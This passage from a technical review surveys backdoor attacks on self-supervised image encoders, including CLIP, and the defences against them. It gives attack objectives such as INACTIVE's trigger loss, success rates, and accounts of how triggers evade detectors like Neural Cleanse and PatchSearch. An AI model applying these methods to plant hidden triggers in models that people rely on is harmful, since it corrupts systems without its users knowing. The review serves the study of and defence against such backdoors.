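The clean encoder has high rates on SVHN at least partly because the target, the digit one, is the most common class there. Accuracy on unpatched images stayed within about a point of the clean encoder's in most cases and rose on SVHN.

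The attack also worked on much larger models. With a 50×50 white square as the trigger, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on an ImageNet encoder released by Google and at least 99.3% of the time on CLIP. The shadow images did not have to resemble the pretraining data. When they were 10,000 photographs of food, the attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder still succeeded 85% to 98% of the time. The attacker could also train one encoder to link three patches of different colours to three different target classes, with success rates above 99% for all three.

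### Where the weakness lies

A small corner patch and a randomly placed 10×10 patch both failed with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could only poison the training data. The BadEncoder results show that a ResNet-18 pretrained with SimCLR can represent a patch as a sign of the target class, so the difficulty must come from how the encoder learns about the patch during poisoned pretraining.

BadEncoder removes several obstacles at once, so it cannot identify the one responsible:

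- **Cropping.** The paper mentions random augmentation only for the reference image, so the encoder apparently sees the patch whole every time.
- **Uniformity.** No term pushes patched images away from one another.
- **Content.** The patched images show all kinds of objects, so the encoder has to let the patch override them.
- **Dose.** With 50,000 shadow images and 200 epochs, the encoder processes 10 million patched images, compared with half a million views, many without the patch, in the CTRL group's CIFAR-10 setting.

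Chen and colleagues also fed chosen pairs to the ordinary contrastive loss, and the attack almost always succeeded. That loss still spreads images apart in methods such as SimCLR, so this uniformity does not prevent a strong patch backdoor when the pairs are suitable. Together, the two results suggest that the main weakness of the plain patch attack is the pairs it produces. However, BadEncoder adds the patch after the encoder has learned about objects, while poisoned pretraining has to teach the encoder both at once.

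Jia and colleagues also removed each term of the loss in turn. Without the first term, the attack's success rate fell to 9.5%, which was inevitable because no other term contains a patched image. Without the second, it fell to 59.2%. Without the third, it fell to 9.1%, and the classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 76.2% to 50.1%, so the classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

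The choice of reference image mattered just as much. With three photographs of trucks, the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier misclassified the second and third photographs, and presumably assigned the patched images to the same wrong classes. A rate of 0.2% is far below the 10% expected from an encoder that ignores the patch, so an attack can score almost zero even when the training loss explicitly ties the patch to one place in feature space. This supports the earlier guess that large patches in contrastive pretraining score near zero because the patched images cluster in the wrong part of feature space.

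### Invisible triggers under the same training

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) tested whether control over training is enough to make any trigger that works in supervised learning work in self-supervised learning. The paper, which is from a different group than CorruptEncoder, replaced BadEncoder's patch with less conspicuous changes. These included WaNet's slight warping of the image, two Instagram colour filters, and CTRL's frequency pattern.

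| Trigger | Mean success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10.9% | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| CTRL | 29.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Kelvin filter | 25.9% | 1.2% | 73.0% |
| Xpro2 filter | 21.5% | 5.9% | 42.4% |
| Visible patch | 96.9% | 96.1% | 98.4% |

Each row covers the same six combinations of pretraining data and final task as the BadEncoder table. The patch figures come from DRUPE, a related attack in which the attacker also controls training. ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, averaged 11.0% on Google's ImageNet encoder.

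WaNet, ISSBA and the Kelvin filter all had high success rates in supervised training, but the supervised and self-supervised experiments differed in attack method as well as in the use of labels. The supervised attack used ordinary data poisoning, while the self-supervised attack fine-tuned an already trained encoder.

### The overlap explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that these triggers resemble the augmentations used in pretraining. An encoder that has learned to give a photograph and its recoloured copy the same features may also give an image the same features with or without a subtle trigger.

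They support this with a theorem. Suppose a perfectly trained encoder gives identical features to all augmented copies of an image:

$$
f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x)) \quad\text{for every image } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \in \mathcal{S}
$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of augmentations. If the trigger $T$ belongs to $\mathcal{S}$, then $f(T(x))$ also equals $f(A_1(x))$. A triggered bus then has the same features as an ordinary augmented bus, so the trigger cannot change the output of a classifier that takes only the features as input. Real encoders are not perfect, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they also learn to ignore changes that are close to the augmentations.

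The theorem is correct but has little bearing on this attacker, who can change the encoder. BadEncoder's loss preserves the features of unaltered shadow images. Apart from the reference image, nothing in the loss preserves the encoder's invariance to augmentation, so fine-tuning could make the encoder respond to one particular recolouring. The theorem also does not cover patches, because stamping a square on the image is not one of the augmentations.

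To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, already pretrained with SimCLR, to distinguish WaNet images from augmented ones. They report that it did this poorly, but give no accuracy. A two-dimensional plot of the features also showed the two groups heavily mixed. These observations fit the explanation, but they would also fit any other reason for the failure, because an encoder that does not respond to a trigger will place triggered images among ordinary variants of the same pictures.

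The success rates also fit the explanation poorly. The colour filters and CTRL alter colour, as the augmentations do, yet on average they succeeded more often than WaNet, which moves pixels. On encoders pretrained with CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate was 16.9% when the final task was STL-10 and 98.0% when it was GTSRB. The pretraining augmentations were the same for both tasks, so their resemblance to the trigger cannot explain the difference. The attacker used a different reference image for each task, and a misclassified reference image can by itself make the attack fail.

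CTRL worked well in its original data-only poisoning experiments, even though the augmentations included colour changes. Training removes differences between the two views of an image, but CTRL's pattern is often present in both, so training may not remove it even if it resembles a colour change.

### Separating the trigger from the augmentations

INACTIVE, the attack that Zhang and colleagues built on their explanation, trains a network $g$ to add the trigger. It compares each triggered image $g(x)$ with an augmented copy $\tilde{x}$ of the same photograph and pushes their colours apart:

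$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{c\in\{H,S,V,L\}} \big\lVert c(g(x)) - c(\tilde{x})\big\rVert_2
$$

The function $c$ extracts the hue, saturation, value (brightness) or lightness of every pixel. Minimising the loss makes the distance larger because of the minus sign. The full objective for $g$ is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{visible}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}
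$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ pulls triggered images towards the reference image, as in BadEncoder. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{visible}}$ penalises visible change, measured by structural similarity, pixel error and two feature comparisons. It sets no fixed limit on this change, so the loss weights determine how much is allowed. The first stage trains the trigger network without the alignment term. Training then alternates between the trigger network and the encoder.

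INACTIVE's attack success rate averaged 99.1% on the six combinations where WaNet's had averaged 10.9%, and 98.7% on Google's ImageNet encoder. These tests cover five datasets. SimCLR was the default training method, but INACTIVE also worked with others. On CIFAR-10 encoders pretrained with MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV (which groups images into clusters), its success rate ranged from 96.9% to 100%. With CLIP it was 99.95%, almost the same as with a white patch.

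Clean accuracy was low for some of the other methods, at 29.0% for SimSiam on GTSRB and 42.8% for BYOL on SVHN. The table gives no figures for unpoisoned encoders, so the attack's effect on clean accuracy is unclear.

INACTIVE's trigger was much harder to see than a patch. With CIFAR-10 encoders, its average pixel error corresponds to a typical change of about 4 levels out of 255, compared with about 50 for BadEncoder's patch. It fooled human judges on 49.5% of images, close to chance, while the patch fooled them on 6.4%.

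### Does the separation explain the success?

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of INACTIVE one at a time, using an encoder pretrained on STL-10:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| No separation term | 67.8% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| No alignment term for the trigger network | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |
| No first stage for the trigger network | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |

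The separation term added 32 to 46 points, but the attack without it still did far better than WaNet. Most of INACTIVE's advantage over WaNet therefore seems to come from optimising the trigger towards the reference image. Skipping the first stage cut success on SVHN by 86 points even with the separation term, which suggests the result depends heavily on how the optimisation starts.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *IPBA*, repeated the test in federated training, where several participants train on their own images and a server averages their networks. One of five participants was malicious and controlled its own training. Removing the separation term reduced success from 99.9% to 42.3%, and removing the alignment term reduced it to 9.7%. The trigger without separation had a slightly larger pixel error than the complete version, so the separation term did not help simply by making the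 trigger stronger. (The formula as printed lacks the minus sign and would pull the two images together, but the text describes the opposite aim.)

The same paper repeats the overlap measurement with another invisible trigger, IBA, again without reporting the classifier's accuracy. It also claims that existing invisible triggers work well in ordinary self-supervised learning and fail only in the federated version. This claim contradicts the results of Zhang and colleagues.

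Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, returned to non-federated training. They found that CTRL's images overlap with augmented ones, then built an attack that adapts its trigger to each image. The table compares success rates for the triggers these papers share and for each paper's own attack. The first column covers six combinations of pretraining data and final task, and the other two cover nine.

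| Trigger | Zhang and colleagues (INACTIVE) | Wang and colleagues (IPBA) | Wang and colleagues (DSBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5–18% | 4–15% | 4–16% |
| CTRL | 3–98% | 41–67% | 41–66% |
| The paper's own attack | 98–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |

WaNet failed in all three papers, but CTRL did not. In the IPBA experiments, CTRL averaged 54%, close to the 58% for BADFSS, a federated attack that uses a visible patch. CTRL's rates with and without federated training differ by less than two points in eight of the nine combinations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that federated training defeats invisible triggers. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent checks on each other.

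DSBA provides some evidence against the need for a separation term. None of its losses pushes triggered images away from augmented ones, yet it succeeded at least 93% of the time, and its feature plot showed the two groups apart. A successful attack may therefore cause separation as well as result from it. DSBA's ablations can't settle this because the method has no separation term to remove. DSBA also reran an earlier version of INACTIVE and got success rates of only 71% to 87%, which suggests that INACTIVE's near-perfect rates depend on implementation details.

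A better test would change the augmentations instead of the trigger. A researcher could pretrain one encoder with colour changes and another without, then apply the same filter trigger and the same BadEncoder fine-tuning to both. If the filter fails because it overlaps with the colour changes, it should work much better on the second encoder.

### No comparison with data-only poisoning

In a table, Zhang and colleagues compare INACTIVE's attack success rates of almost 100% on CIFAR-10 with the published rates for CTRL and BLTO, which attack only by poisoning images. They acknowledge that the attackers differ but still present the table as evidence that INACTIVE is more effective. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because only INACTIVE's attacker controls the training and can check the encoder before publishing it.

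The main INACTIVE tables also omit the trigger's success rate on clean encoders. This rate matters because an optimised trigger can affect even a clean encoder, as BLTO's did.

The ranking of triggers changes when the attacker also controls training. CTRL beat the patch in the original CTRL experiments, where the attacker could only alter the data, but the visible patch was far more reliable than CTRL when the attacker controlled training.

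## Defence trials and what they show about trigger choice

Many backdoor defences rely on one property of the trigger. A fixed patch is small, local and constant, whereas CTRL's pattern is constant but covers the whole image, and BLTO's covers the whole image and varies from image to image. If a defence detects the patch but misses the other two, it probably relies on the trigger being small and local. These comparisons are rarely controlled, because different groups tested different triggers on different datasets. Contrastive training also weakens several defences, even against the same patch.

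### PatchSearch

PatchSearch, which Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, removes patched images from the training set. The defender needs the training data but no labels, no trusted clean images and no knowledge of the trigger or target class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
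2. For a given image, find the region that does most to place it in its cluster. PatchSearch uses Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that drive a classifier's output, with the cluster centres standing in for a classifier. It then cuts out the 60×60 square with the highest values.
3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other images, chosen from near the centres of their clusters so that they are hard to move. The poison score is the number that switch to the first image's cluster. A square of dog fur should move few of them, and a trigger the encoder has learned should move many.
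4. Score two images from each cluster, discard the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. This scores about 8,000 images, or 6% of the dataset.
5. Paste the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images onto training images and train a small classifier to recognise the result. Delete every training image that the classifier flags, then train a new encoder on the rest.

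Tejankar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with the ten patches and target classes from the original attack. ViT-B in the table is a large vision transformer, and MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo v2.

| Encoder | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images among the top 20 | Share of all poison removed | Share of removed images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
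| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% |

The defence therefore deletes almost as many clean images as poisoned ones, but the loss is small in a dataset of 127,000. With BYOL it removed about 1,115 images, including nearly all of the 650 poisoned ones. On a dataset with no poison it removed about 6,000, which lowered the vision transformer's accuracy on patched images from 64.6% to 63.2%. The search took 1.5 hours for that network, compared with about 16 hours for pretraining.

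The next table gives the false positives among the 4,950 patched test images. It includes i-CutMix, an augmentation that Tejankar and colleagues tested as a simpler defence.

| Encoder | Poisoning rate | No poison | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 27 | 1,709 | 242 | 40 | 19 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1.0% | 27 | 2,536 | 434 | 76 | 41 |
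| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 35 | 703 | 124 | 37 | 29 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 25 | 2,080 | 365 | 33 | 23 |

Without a defence, the patch succeeded against the vision transformer 34.5% of the time at 0.5% poisoning and 51.2% at 1%, so it also works on larger networks. The counts for MoCo v2 and BYOL are about one and a half times those of the original experiments. Tejankar and colleagues placed the patch at random but left a 25% margin on every side, which keeps it out of the corners that most crops miss. They took the procedure from the original attack's code, so the original experiments may have had the same margin. If the later reruns had no such margin, that would be another reason for their lower success rates on ImageNet-100.

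PatchSearch depends on the encoder having learned the trigger. With MoCo v2 on ResNet-18, where the attack was weakest, only 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. The researchers therefore used the vision transformer to clean that dataset and trained MoCo v2 on the rest. When a backdoor is weak, PatchSearch can miss poisoned images that would do more damage to a different encoder, so a defender is better off searching with an encoder that learns patch triggers easily.

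### Larger patches and whole-image triggers

The defender does not know the size of the patch, and a badly chosen window makes PatchSearch much less accurate. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several windows and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average. In their tests, that window also gave the best detection. With BYOL and "Rottweiler" as the target, PatchSearch cut false positives from 1,588 to 25 for a 75×75 patch and from 2,482 to 35 for a 100×100 patch. It also cut them from 1,997 to 42 when each poisoned image carried five 50×50 patches, which together cover about a quarter of the picture.

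These undefended counts conflict with the patch-size results on CIFAR-10, where a patch covering 22% of the image succeeded only 2% of the time with BYOL. The 100×100 patch covers about 20% of an ImageNet photograph and succeeded about half the time, though that result comes from a single target class. The five patches succeeded 40% of the time against the vision transformer. Large patches therefore do not always fail as they did on CIFAR-10. A photograph with a fifth of its area hidden may still show enough detail to identify a dog, while a 32×32 image may not.

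All of these tests used patch triggers. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that the defence assumes a patch smaller than the objects of interest. If a faint trigger covers the whole image, a square cut from that image contains only part of the pattern and whatever object was underneath. Pasting the square onto other images would probably move few of them to a different cluster, so the poison score would stay low.

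### Mixing in pieces of other photographs

The i-CutMix augmentation pastes a random piece of another training image onto each image and divides the loss between the two according to their share of the area. It removed between 82% and 86% of the false positives, and with both versions of MoCo it also raised clean accuracy by about five points. To find out which part was responsible, Tejankar and colleagues changed it step by step, using MoCo v3 and "Rottweiler":

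| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.5% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 268 |
| Pasted pieces, undivided loss | 71.4% | 104 |
| Pasted black boxes | 71.5% | 1,333 |
| Pasted noise | 70.5% | 1,480 |

Hiding part of the image did almost nothing, so the content of the pasted piece must matter. Tejankar and colleagues think the pieces force the encoder to rely on the whole image instead of one small region. In support, they found that i-CutMix also reduced the influence of ordinary squares in encoders trained on clean data, by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo v3.

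Another explanation is that some of the pasted pieces contain the trigger patch, so it no longer appears only on images of Rottweilers. This would also explain why the undivided loss did better, assuming it matches each mixed image only to the image underneath. The divided loss still pulls a cat image with a pasted patch partly towards the Rottweiler image that the piece came from.

If i-CutMix works by discouraging reliance on small regions, it should do little against CTRL, whose trigger is a wave spread across the whole image. If it works by spreading the trigger across classes, it might weaken CTRL too, because every pasted piece of a poisoned image carries some of the wave. No experiment has tested i-CutMix on a whole-image trigger.

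### Retraining on clean data

Distillation trains a new student network to copy a suspect encoder using only clean images. Saha and colleagues used a version that needs no labels. For each clean image, their method uses the suspect encoder to compute the image's similarity to a random set of anchor images, then turns the values into a probability distribution. The student learns to reproduce that distribution. Because no training image contains the patch, the student isn't directly trained to copy the encoder's response to it.

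They applied this to MoCo v2 encoders with 1% poisoning on ImageNet-100:

| Clean share of the dataset used | Accuracy on clean images | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

Even 5% of the data was enough to remove nearly all of the backdoor, but the student model lost 18 points of accuracy. In the same setting, PatchSearch used no trusted data and left 50 false positives, with an accuracy of 49.4%.

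Distillation looks much weaker against BLTO. Sun and colleagues distilled a poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder using the entire clean training set, and the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 81.1%. The experiments differ in dataset, number of classes, amount of clean data and strength of the original backdoor, so they do not directly measure how much the trigger matters. The poor result against BLTO is more striking because the defender in that test had the larger share of clean data.

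Distillation may nevertheless have removed what the poisoning added. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, clean CIFAR-10 encoders already put 81% to 90% of BLTO-triggered images in the target class. The distilled student's 81.1% is at the bottom of that range, so a student that had lost the backdoor completely could still score about that high. A researcher could test this by distilling an unpoisoned encoder in the same way and applying the same trigger. If that student also scored about 80%, the remaining success would not come from the poison.

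Retraining the whole network on clean labelled images is a simpler option. For the patch on MoCo v3, it reduced the average false positives from 1,709 to 686, which still leaves a success rate of 14%. After Tejankar and colleagues retrained a poisoned masked autoencoder with the same ViT-B design, it averaged only 98 false positives. Retraining may have hidden a stronger backdoor in the masked autoencoder, but it probably does not explain the whole difference between the two pretraining methods. The comparison is not exact, since the masked autoencoder's average covers four target classes instead of ten and its retraining lasted 90 epochs instead of 30.

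### The same defence with and without labels

Most backdoor defences were developed for supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10, using the same patched images for supervised and contrastive training, so the patch cannot explain any difference in results. They did the same for CTRL's frequency trigger.

The loss-based filter is Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags the training images whose loss drops fastest. SCAn flags a class whose features resemble a mixture of two groups. STRIP overlays other images on an input and flags it if the classifier's prediction hardly changes. In the first three rows of the table, a higher percentage means better detection. The SCAn and STRIP figures allow false alarms on 1% of clean images.

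| Defence | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive | Frequency, supervised | Frequency, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based filter, flagging 1% of images | 93.6% | 0.8% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn | 71.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| STRIP | 2.4% | 0.8% | not reported | 1.1% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 4.57 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.72 |

Neural Cleanse tests the finished classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign clean images from all other classes to that class. A class that needs an unusually small change probably has a backdoor, and an anomaly index above 2 counts as a detection. With the patch trigger, the index was far above 2 after supervised training and well below 2 after contrastive training.

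A weaker attack does not explain this drop. On CIFAR-10 the patch worked at least as well with contrastive training as with supervised training, yet Neural Cleanse found only the supervised backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation keeps Neural Cleanse's search from recovering a stable trigger. The training setting alone can evidently defeat both Neural Cleanse and the loss-based filter.

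The filter does keep some of its signal, however. When it flagged 5% of the images in contrastive training, it caught 24.3% of the patched ones and 39.6% of those with the frequency trigger, about five and eight times what random selection would catch. When it flagged 20%, it caught 43.6% and 63.6%. The low poisoning rate, to which Li and colleagues mainly attribute the rise, cannot explain a result so far above chance. The losses of many poisoned images apparently fall somewhat faster than average, but not fast enough to put them in the top 1%. A defender would still have to discard thousands of clean images to remove less than half of the patched ones.

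SCAn's results depend more on the trigger. With the patch, it did only 8.5 points worse under contrastive training, and it detected 76.7% of the patched images at a 2% false-alarm rate. With the frequency trigger, it detected 28% of the triggered images at every threshold tested. But the test favoured SCAn, because half of the images it examined were triggered and it had 1,000 clean images for reference.

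STRIP failed on the patch for a different reason. It works only when the trigger overrides everything else in the image, and a patch learned from correctly labelled images often does not. STRIP also failed after supervised training when the patched images had their true labels. It worked only when the labels were false, finding 30.6% of triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.8% at 2%.

Neural Cleanse also missed the frequency trigger in the supervised network, where the index was only 1.47, although Li and colleagues describe the method as successful against supervised attacks. It searches for a small change, so it is poorly suited to a pattern that covers the whole image. Sun and colleagues found that it also missed BLTO, with an index of 1.34. SSL-Cleanse, a related method for self-supervised encoders, missed BLTO with an index of 1.56. DECREE, which reconstructs a trigger from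 the encoder alone and raises an alarm if the trigger is small enough, missed it too. Sun and colleagues did not run these detectors on a patch, so their tests do not show how much of the failure comes from the trigger and how much from contrastive training.

### Filtering by density

Some defences assume that triggered images form a separate group from the clean images of the target class. Li and colleagues tested one of these, activation clustering, on the frequency trigger, and it failed to identify the target class even when they supplied the class labels. This failure would be expected, since triggered and target-class features overlap in contrastive encoders.

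Li and colleagues instead built a filter on the tight clustering of images with the frequency trigger. They extract features for all training images, run a clustering algorithm and delete the densest clusters. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the filter gave these results:

| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size setting | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
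| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned images to stop the attack. In the last row it missed about 55 of 2,500, and the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time on the retrained encoder. A slower clustering algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate without removing any clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours instead of about ten seconds.

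This defence requires a trigger that draws poisoned images together, as a constant pattern does, but the trigger need not be small or local. A pattern that varies between images may also do this, since in experiments by Sun and colleagues the BLTO images were packed more tightly than those with the patch or CTRL. Density filtering is therefore worth trying against all three, but Li and colleagues tested it only on the frequency trigger. The patch could be harder to find, because an encoder that responds weakly to it may leave the poisoned images scattered among the clean ones.

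ASSET is the only filter that Sun and colleagues tried on BLTO. It lowers the loss on a clean set and raises it on the suspect data to make the network behave differently on poisoned and clean images. It flagged 5.4% of the poisoned images and, according to the text, 32.2% of the clean ones, so random flagging would have done better.

### Pruning and adversarial training

A defender who has only the finished encoder can try to remove the parts that respond to a trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images. In the supervised network, Li and colleagues reduced the frequency trigger's success to zero by removing about 240 neurons. In contrastive encoders, pruning lowered clean accuracy along with attack success, and stopping the attack required removing almost all the neurons.

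Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) needs no images at all. For every channel in a convolutional layer, it calculates from the weights an upper bound on how strongly the channel can react to a change in its input. It removes each channel whose bound exceeds

$$
\mu_k + u\,\sigma_k
$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in layer $k$, and the defender chooses $u$. A lower $u$ removes more channels. The rule does not use the size, position or shape of a trigger.

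CLP with $u$ set to 2.4 reduced the frequency trigger's success rate to 14.3%, while the contrastive encoder kept a clean accuracy of 80.4%. Suitable values of $u$ ran from 2.2 to 3.0, a much narrower range than the 1.8 to 6.5 that worked in the supervised network. Li and colleagues also applied CLP after an incomplete round of density filtering, and it lowered the success rate from 43.8% to 12.6%.

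CLP did much less against BLTO. At $u=4.0$, the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time, down from 90.3%. This setting of $u$ is outside the range that worked against the frequency trigger, but Sun and colleagues also tried values from 0 to 5.5, and BLTO's success rate stayed high at most settings that left clean accuracy above 80%.

I-BAU, a form of adversarial training that used the whole clean, labelled training set, was the most effective defence in the comparison. It reduced BLTO's success rate to 56.9%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 80.3%. Only I-BAU brought the success rate well below what BLTO achieves on clean encoders. This fits the view that much of BLTO's effect is an adversarial perturbation, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small, harmful changes in general, while removing channels or distilling on clean images is not designed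 to do so.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that both supervised detectors and those designed for self-supervised learning had difficulty detecting their attack, Noisy Alignment. The attack uses an ordinary fixed patch, so a small, local and constant trigger does not guarantee detection. The backdoor depends on the patch and target object appearing together. Chen and colleagues also designed a defence specifically for this attack, which they say eliminates the backdoor by disrupting that co-occurrence.

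Such a defence has to change the training data or the way training makes views, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished encoder. It was tested against poisoned pretraining, however, and its success supports the explanation for why composite images work. The defence targets the arrangement of the image rather than the appearance of the trigger, which fits the finding that Noisy Alignment worked at least as well with a blended pattern as with a patch.

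Much of the other recent work examines images when the model is in use. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the suspect image and access to the encoder's features, without training data, clean images or labels. Its threat model includes encoders that an attacker has tampered with and encoders pretrained on poisoned data.

BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16×16 grid and covers the tiles one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are hidden because beyond that even clean images' features change abruptly. It runs the encoder on the original and on each partly covered copy. If a trigger controls the encoder's output, covering a few tiles should make little difference. Once the trigger stops working, the features should jump to those of the ordinary image. A clean image's features should change more evenly.

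To detect the jump, the method groups the feature vectors $e_0, e_1, \dots$ by distance. The radius for grouping comes from the first $k=5$ vectors:

$$
r = s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right)
$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. In a triggered image, the first five vectors are almost identical, which makes the radius small and leaves the later jump as a gap between two groups. In a clean image, the early changes are about as large as the later ones, so all the vectors join into one group. The detector flags any image that produces more than one.

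This design does not require a small or local trigger. Huang and colleagues argue that earlier detectors based on attention maps fail on blended triggers because these detectors rely on attention being concentrated in one spot. They say that blended and patch triggers both suppress the encoder's response to the rest of the image. They report that BackdoorIDS outperforms existing defences across several attack types and on convolutional networks, vision transformers, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images.

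Choosing $s$ may still be hard without clean images to calibrate it. A lower value catches more triggered images but raises more false alarms. The best value also depends on the encoder, because large pretrained encoders produce smaller early changes on clean images. The method is also slow because it runs the encoder about 190 times per image. It blocks individual inputs but does not remove the backdoor.

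BackdoorIDS should work best on strong backdoors, such as BadEncoder's. When pretraining data is poisoned with a plain patch, the original object often still strongly influences the features. Covering tiles then changes the features from the start, as it does in a clean image, and there may be no clear jump. Missing such an image usually does little harm, because the classifier will often still recognise the object.
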